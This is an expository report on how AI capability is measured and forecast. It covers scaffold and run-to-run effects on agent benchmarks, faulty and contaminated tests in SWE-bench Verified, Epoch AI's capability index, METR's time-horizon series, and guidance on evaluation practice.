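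Scaffolds often have a large effect on scores for tasks that require tools and many steps. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code.

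The effect also depends on the model. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long multilingual tasks, ran each model in four scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code but 69.8% in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four. So Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.1 by about 14 points in Claude Code and trailed it by about 8 in Codex.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled comparison on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks such as finding facts online and reading files. Five models attempted 139 questions up to three times in each of three scaffolds. These were the gaps between the best and worst scaffold on the harder questions:

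| Model | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 |

A software defect stopped some of the Claude runs, and the table counts these as failures. Excluding those runs doubles Claude Opus 4.7's gap between the best and worst scaffold to 28 points. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the scaffolds organise the work. Chance alone would produce some gap, because the best score minus the worst is never negative.

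Changing the scaffold reorders the models more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the agreement between model rankings in different scaffolds at 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, though the second figure could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58.

Scaffolds also affect cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases on a public leaderboard where changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold cut equals roughly two years of progress.

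An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, between runs with the most and least computing resources. Terminal-Bench's organisers have since adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, running the tasks with ample resources to find limits that would not affect the scores.

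### Repeated runs and extra attempts

An agent's score varies even when testers change nothing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, with ten full runs of each combination. Within each combination, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. In one scaffold, for example, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%, with single runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%.

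The standard deviation between runs of the same system was often about 1.5 points. The gap between single runs of two systems therefore has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so an improvement of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each system reduces the standard deviation of the gap to about 0.9 points.

Setting the temperature to zero should in theory make every run identical, but it did not. It also changed the performance being measured. A version of Qwen3-32B further trained for coding fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures.

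Changing the number of attempts has a much larger effect. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems on an average attempt. Counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeded raised the score to 76.2%, while requiring all five to succeed lowered it to 49.1%.

### Faulty tests and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real fault that programmers have already fixed. A model writes its own fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove unsuitable problems from a larger set. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

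One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only 3 points above the record of 80.9%.

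GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which pointed to contamination. In one case the tests required an option that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned when the software's developers had added it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes. Because GPT-5 had the answers, it could have revealed some of them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such leaks. The results show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

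OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026 (the date is from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are faulty. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, models must be passing some of the faulty tasks, because the sound ones make up only about 70% of the total. This can happen because some tests accept incomplete fixes.

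Lenient tests are also a problem in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The top five agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Some of these changes were to be expected, because neighbouring entries near the top typically differ by a single problem, but the former leader dropped to fifth place.

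Fixing a benchmark's faulty tasks can change scores without changing the ranking much. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and issued a corrected version. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.96.

### Comparison with a year's progress

Converting these effects into time makes them easier to compare with progress. On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, or 1 point a month. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by about 7 points a month. On ImageNet, with five answers per photograph, it rose by an average of 2.8 points a year between 2012 and 2017.

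| Benchmark | What changed | Effect in points | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | New photographs, best model | 6 | 2 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | Scaffold, Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15 | 15 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Stricter tests, top five agents | 14.6 | 15 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Scaffold, GPT-5 | Up to 11 | 11 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nothing, ten runs of one system | 2.2 to 6.0 | 2 to 6 months |
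| SWE-bench Pro | Scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.5 | 6 weeks |

These conversions are rough because they depend on how fast scores were rising at the time. Recht and colleagues equated the same 6-point fall on ImageNet with five years of progress, since progress had slowed as scores approached the ceiling. Changing the scaffold shifted scores by a similar number of points on both coding benchmarks, but those points represent far more time on the one where progress had slowed.

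### Why a constant error would matter less

A large error from the procedure need not spoil a trend. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the scores that two years' systems would get under an ideal procedure, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the errors that the actual procedure adds. The measured gain is

$$(A_2 + e_2) - (A_1 + e_1) = (A_2 - A_1) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

If a poor scaffold lowers every system's score by 10 points, a true rise from 60% to 70% appears as a rise from 50% to 60%, so the measured gain is correct even though both scores are too low. If the scaffold lowers the newer system's score by only 4 points, the measured score rises from 50% to 66%, and 6 of those 16 points are not real progress.

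The ImageNet retest is encouraging on this point. AlexNet scored 12.5 points lower on the new photographs and PNASNet 10.7 points lower, a difference of only 1.8 points between models about six years apart.

Scaffold effects seem less stable. In PolyWorkBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12.6 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code but 8.6 points higher in Codex, so the choice of scaffold changed measured progress by 4 points. Figures in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) suggest that scaffolds may matter less for newer models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. However, the second range mixes two models and covers fewer scaffolds.

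Other results don't show a general decline. Starace predicted smaller gaps for more capable models, but Claude Opus 4.7 had a larger gap than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the harder questions. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven scaffolds, the correlation between a model's average score and its variation across scaffolds was −0.73 on one measure of success and +0.16 on another. Both studies compare models at a single point in time, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues write that their own data cannot show how scaffolds have changed over the years.

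Contamination can change abruptly from one version of a model to the next. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that on 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1. Asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the exact ranges of all four voices, which the tests checked but the instructions did not contain. If such knowledge raised the newer model's score, a chart of the two versions would show the increase as progress, even if the testers had used the same tasks, scaffold and computing budget for both.

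## Statistical scales that join different tests, and forecasts made from them

Because most benchmarks stay useful for only a few years, two organisations have tried to build longer series by putting easy and hard tests on one scale. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of existing benchmarks into an index. METR, the non-profit that assessed Anthropic's rate of progress, gives AI systems tasks of very different lengths and estimates the length of task each system can complete.

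### How Epoch AI joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

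A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. It is steep if the benchmark's items are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from very easy to very hard. The formula is close to the Rasch model from educational testing, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

Four imaginary models and two tests are enough to show how the linking works:

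| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | not tested |
| Model Q | 88% | 27% |
| Model R | 95% | 50% |
| Model S | not tested | 73% |

If we set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, a model's capability equals its log-odds on that test, which is 0 for P, about 2 for Q and about 3 for R. On the hard test, Q has log-odds of −1 and R has 0. The two models are 1 unit apart on both tests, so the hard test also has a slope of 1. R scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty equals R's capability, 3. S has log-odds of 1 on the hard test, so its capability is 4. P and S never took the same test, but their capabilities are 4 units apart, and S should score about 98% on the easy test.

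This result depends on two models, Q and R, having taken both tests. If only Q had taken both, the hard test could equally well have a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5, and S would have a capability of 3 instead of 4. R's score rules this out, because R would have scored 73% on the hard test with those values.

The example began by fixing the easy test's values because the scores alone cannot determine them. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. The researchers therefore fixed one real benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, a one-unit increase in capability raises a model's log-odds on WinoGrande by 1.

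The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with scores on fewer than four. The scores cover only 19% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but they overlap enough to connect the benchmarks. Finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once takes a computer a few seconds. Epoch AI measured some of the scores itself with a consistent procedure and took the rest from outside sources. Those sources often used different scaffolds for different models, so the index also includes some of the differences described in the retests.

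In these data, the estimated capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 had 2.09 and GPT-5 had 2.65, so a year's progress was about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The fit does not use release dates, so the steady rise was not built into it. However, as with other item-response models, the distances between AI models depend on the assumed curve.

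A forecaster can convert the trend back into scores on a single test. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, for example, GPT-5 should score 57%, the best model a year later 80%, and the best model a year after that 92%. Unlike a straight line through past scores, this forecast can never exceed 100%. The forecasts are least reliable for new and very hard benchmarks, where forecasters need them most. Few models have scored well on these benchmarks, and the researchers think the fit overestimates their difficulty.

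Epoch AI tested the index on simulated data and could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. The simulations contained one abrupt change, which is easier to detect than a gradual one. An index also can't identify the cause of a speed-up. METR thought AI had probably contributed much of the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's version of the index, but according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR cited no decisive evidence for this.

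### What a single number hides

A single number cannot show that a model is strong at coding but weak at pictures. The researchers accept this and chose a single number mainly for simplicity. They also looked for scores that it predicts poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability number predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

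They reply that the index predicts most scores well anyway. It explains 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. However, the data include both very weak and very strong models, and almost any measure of general ability would explain much of the difference between them. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. Among models so close together, specialisation may matter more than general capability.

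Specialisation also makes the trend depend on which benchmarks the index includes. Suppose a new model improves by 1 unit on coding tests and on nothing else. If half of its scores come from coding tests, its estimated capability rises by roughly half a unit, and if a fifth do, by roughly a fifth of a unit. A forecaster interested in translation could see the index rise even if no system had become better at translating.

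### How METR computes a time horizon

METR bases its scale on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person only seconds. Another 97 are software tasks that take between 1 minute and 30 hours, and the last 7 are the machine-learning problems of RE-Bench, which take about eight hours each.

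They then paid skilled programmers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. These people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth fails, the length is 60 minutes. For 21 tasks without usable human times, researchers estimated the length themselves.

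Next, each AI system attempts every task about eight times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each system, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon. The other parameter, $\beta$, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting software tries different values of $h$ and $\beta$ until the predicted success rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. For a system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.86, the curve gives:

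| Length of task for a person | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

METR groups tasks that are variations on one another into families, and gives less weight to each task in a larger family. A task from a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task with no variations, so the whole family counts as 4 tasks instead of 16.

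METR's curve has almost the same form as Epoch AI's. The main difference is that METR bases the difficulty of a task on how long it takes humans, while Epoch AI infers the difficulty of a benchmark from the models' scores. METR can therefore report its results in minutes and hours.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They trust this rate more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every system's horizon together.

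They also calculated 80% horizons, which were 4 to 6 times shorter and doubled every 204 days. The close agreement between the two doubling times gives limited reassurance, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) points out that improvement on the longest tasks can flatten a system's curve and lower its 80% horizon.

A horizon measures the length of a task by how long people take, not by how long the AI system works. Systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at the horizon applies to tasks of that length as a group, not to each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the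 rest.

The human times come from people who are new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues used real faults in METR's own software as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the software's maintainers did. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to less than half an hour of work for an experienced employee.

### Three versions of the horizon series

METR has changed its tasks twice since March 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also revised 53 others, for reasons such as confusing instructions or scoring errors. The number of tasks of at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31.

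The change affected recent growth much more than the long trend:

| Systems released | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row changed little partly because METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and used their old horizons in both columns. The doubling time since 2023 became a fifth shorter because older systems' horizons fell while newer ones' rose. The original GPT-4's horizon dropped from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 61 times as long on the new ones. The same two systems, released 29 months apart, are separated by 4.7 doublings on the old tasks and 5.9 on the new ones.

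METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It retested only 14 of the 33 systems in the first version. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major scaffold changes, and some had been well behind the best systems when they came out.

METR had also moved to new testing software, and it measured the effect separately by running five systems on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, and o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with the new software, but the change was not statistically significant. METR also tested three systems on the new tasks with both programs, and each system's horizon was nearly the same with either one.

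A different set of tasks can change the doubling time even more. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which already had estimates of how long its problems take people, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. Their own tasks gave 143 days for systems from 2024. They suggest that the SWE-bench estimates may be too short for the easier problems, because the estimates assume programmers who know the code well.

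The third version appeared on 20 November 2026 with METR's new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

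That is about 110 days, which is longer than version 1.1's 89 days for systems since 2024 and shorter than its 131 days for those since 2023. Both the tasks and the systems differ between the versions, so these figures can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026. All three indicate faster growth than the original figure of 207 days did.

### What happened at the ceiling

METR can estimate a system's horizon well only if the system fails some tasks and completes others. Version 1.1 had no task longer than 30 hours, and the best systems reached this limit within weeks of its release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

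The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. That is 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at version 1.1's rate since 2023. In an interview for *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Becker's figure of 14.5 hours probably dates from before 3 March, when METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. The software had included a penalty that made all the curves too flat. The penalty lengthened the horizons of the strongest systems by up to 20% and tended to shorten those of weak ones, which made progress look slightly faster than it was.

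Near the ceiling, even the correct version can give a system a longer 50% horizon because it occasionally fails very easy tasks. Those failures flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

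The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. Outsiders can read 34 of the 228 tasks, and leaving these out lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Most other systems' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, although such contamination would explain the larger drop. Nearly all the drop came from the RE-Bench problems, where the goal is to produce code or models that perform as well as possible, and Claude Opus 4.6 seems especially good at such work. METR thinks the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimated horizon.

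By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results that month but published no horizons for several other leading systems. The missing horizons matter for a yearly series because forecasters wanted to know at that time whether progress had sped up.

### Reanalyses of METR's data

METR's curve assumes that tasks become harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time humans take to complete them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They used the results of 26 systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with the time humans take, allowing any smooth curve that never falls.

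They found that difficulty rises steadily with task length for the shortest tasks and for those longer than half an hour, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A system therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

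According to Lee, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that increase lies in the flat stretch, so it may represent a fairly small improvement in ability. The horizons of later systems have doubled at least as fast, on tasks where each doubling is harder. If ability is measured by the difficulty of the tasks that systems can complete, progress since 2024 has probably sped up more than the horizons alone show. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

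Another reanalysis looked at errors in the human completion times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it is based on one or two people's times or a researcher's guess. In METR's own study of these errors, 80% of successful human attempts were within a factor of about 3 of the estimated true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses were within a factor of 4.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours could become 28 hours or 5 hours.

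Such an error doesn't change the trend because it affects old and new systems equally, as a constant error from a poor scaffold would. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, GPT-4's horizon also rises, from 4 minutes to 9. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is still 180 times as long, so the number of doublings between them is the same.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the trend. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for a typical programmer, recent systems' horizons are too short as well, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

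Some of the proposed corrections would raise horizons, while others would lower them. Accounting for people who failed raises horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that half the people who try it fail is harder than the successful times suggest. METR's analysis of noise suggests that the best systems' horizons may be too high, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have had their length overestimated. Correcting for this might cut the highest horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no cut to 60%.

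### How forecasts from these series fared

Forecasters have to decide which part of the series to extend, and for 2026 the choice made a fivefold difference. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of about 5 hours. Extending version 1.1's three trends from there to the end of 2026 gives:

| Trend extended | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 20 hours |
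| Since 2023 | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 114 hours |

On 14 January 2026, two weeks before version 1.1 appeared, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Cotra started from the long trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the estimate because recent progress might have been faster.

Claude Opus 4.6 arrived a few weeks later. On 5 March Cotra, by then working at METR, called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but argued that the model could already do most of METR's longest tasks at least sometimes. After ten more months of rapid progress, AI systems would probably no longer fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December.

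Faisal's figure for November is a working week, or about 40 hours. This is well above Cotra's first median, at the upper end of the first range, and less than half of the revised figure. The comparison is rough because METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, while Cotra's forecasts concerned the kind of task in the old set. The old set could not have shown whether the forecasts were right either, because in February the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already extended from well below Cotra's first range to well above it.

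Cotra also doubts that the measure still makes sense for very long tasks. Unlike fixing a single fault, a project that takes a person several months usually consists of many shorter tasks, much like a test with a hundred sums. If AI systems that handle 80-hour tasks can divide projects among themselves, they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects this to work only in part, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. A colleague has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time.

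Other forecasts from the horizon series missed in both directions:

- In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at a fast scenario in which horizons would already have reached 8 hours. GPT-5's was between 2 and 4 hours, depending on the version of METR's tasks. The best estimate passed 8 hours six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6.
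- In April 2026, Lee extended a doubling time of six or seven months and expected week-long tasks in 2027. METR reported them in November 2026.
- In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, for some time between mid-2028 and mid-2031. From 40 hours in November 2026, that is about two more doublings. Systems would get there in mid-2027 at the latest rate, and around the start of 2028 even at the original one.

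Forecasts have been overtaken even faster for a related measure, the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out any reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites a forecast, based on data up to April 2026, whose median was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Its estimate for the end of the decade was 30 minutes. GPT-6 Astra reached about 30 minutes in 2026, though the exact figure is uncertain because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used to estimate it.

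Forecasters could not have determined which trend to choose by using more careful statistics. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to the version 1.1 data. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely, and only later results can distinguish between them.

Small uncertainties in Epoch AI's index also become large when forecasters convert index values to horizons. Its developers extended the index's trend to October 2028 and predicted a capability of about 4.4, equivalent to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Over three years, a fairly narrow range of growth rates, from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, produces an elevenfold range of horizons.

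*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from Epoch AI's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. For 1 September 2026, the index implied that the best systems had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put those at about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam used each company's own model on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extended trends had predicted.

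This is good evidence that a horizon on METR's tasks does not carry over directly to everyday research, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. If the companies' figures count the time of employees who know the work well, the 5- to 18-fold difference METR found between contractors and maintainers could account for much of a 33-fold gap. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of requests are impossible or too vague, a system must complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. Naam discusses impossible tasks and the objections that the index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

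### Whether the two scales confirm each other

Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons agree closely. The researchers behind the index used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a formula,

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives a horizon of 181 minutes, between the 138 and 214 minutes of METR's two versions.

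Part of this agreement was bound to appear, because both measures rose steeply over the same years, and two rising series correlate even if their causes are different. A stronger test would be to remove the common trend and check whether systems that score unusually high for their release date on one scale also do so on the other.

The doubling time calculated from the index depends on METR's data, so it is not a second estimate. At 0.55 units a year, the formula multiplies horizons by 7.6 a year, so they double about every four months. The researchers obtained the 3.69 in the formula by fitting it to METR's horizons. If those horizons had grown half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the fitted number would have been about half as large, and the calculation would have given the slower rate.

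The two scales have some separate sources of error. Mistakes in human times affect only METR's horizons. The index relies partly on scores that other people measured with different scaffolds, while METR runs its own tests. So the agreement between the scales makes it unlikely that bad human times or inconsistent scaffolds created the rapid growth.

Other errors could affect both scales. METR compared different fields and found similar exponential growth in each, but a critic of METR, writing in Transformer, argues that the other benchmarks in that comparison also contain unrealistic tasks, that many of their human completion times are guesses, and that developers train their models hard for all of them. This criticism applies in part to Epoch AI's index, which consists of well-known benchmarks. If developers concentrate on problems that software can mark, both scales will rise faster than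 ability at other work.

A second measure adds little if its errors are strongly correlated with those of the first. If two estimates each have a typical error of 20% and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 14%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 19%.

Better confirmation would come from work that developers have not trained their models for and that people have to judge, and the first results of this kind are much less impressive. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the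 top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

These results concern the level of ability, while the two scales mainly measure its growth. Models could be poor at such work and still be improving at it just as quickly. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that systems did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate as on tidier ones. To find out whether this also holds for work that needs judgment, researchers will need to give later models the same tasks and have people grade the answers by the same standard.

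## What a lasting programme has to fix in advance

Researchers can test later systems on the same tasks and mark them by the same standard only if somebody kept the tasks, the marking rules and some of the old systems. WMT's organisers did not keep any translation systems to rerun, and by 2026 METR could no longer test some of the models in its first series. Public bodies and researchers have begun to publish rules that would prevent such losses, though most are voluntary and some are still drafts.

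### Guidance from public bodies

NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models, is the nearest thing to an official standard in the United States. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, but does not seem to have issued a final version.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its guidance. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed the guidance at a meeting in Seoul in July. The network recommends that every test carry a version number such as 1.0.0. The first figure changes when the design changes, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. A forecaster can then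 see that scores from versions 1.4.2 and 2.0.0 come from different designs and should not be subtracted from each other.

Testers should also keep every question and answer, and record the exact model, its provider, the version of the testing code and all the settings. If someone later finds a mistake in the answer key, the organisers can rescore the old answers without rerunning the models. The network also considers it best practice to write and approve the test plan and a draft report before getting access to the model.

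The network recommends that testers adjust prompts on different items from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the score. This makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, it would raise the standard error at 80% accuracy from 1.3 percentage points to between 2.3 and 2.8. A yearly programme can avoid this loss of precision by tuning on items that it retired in earlier years.

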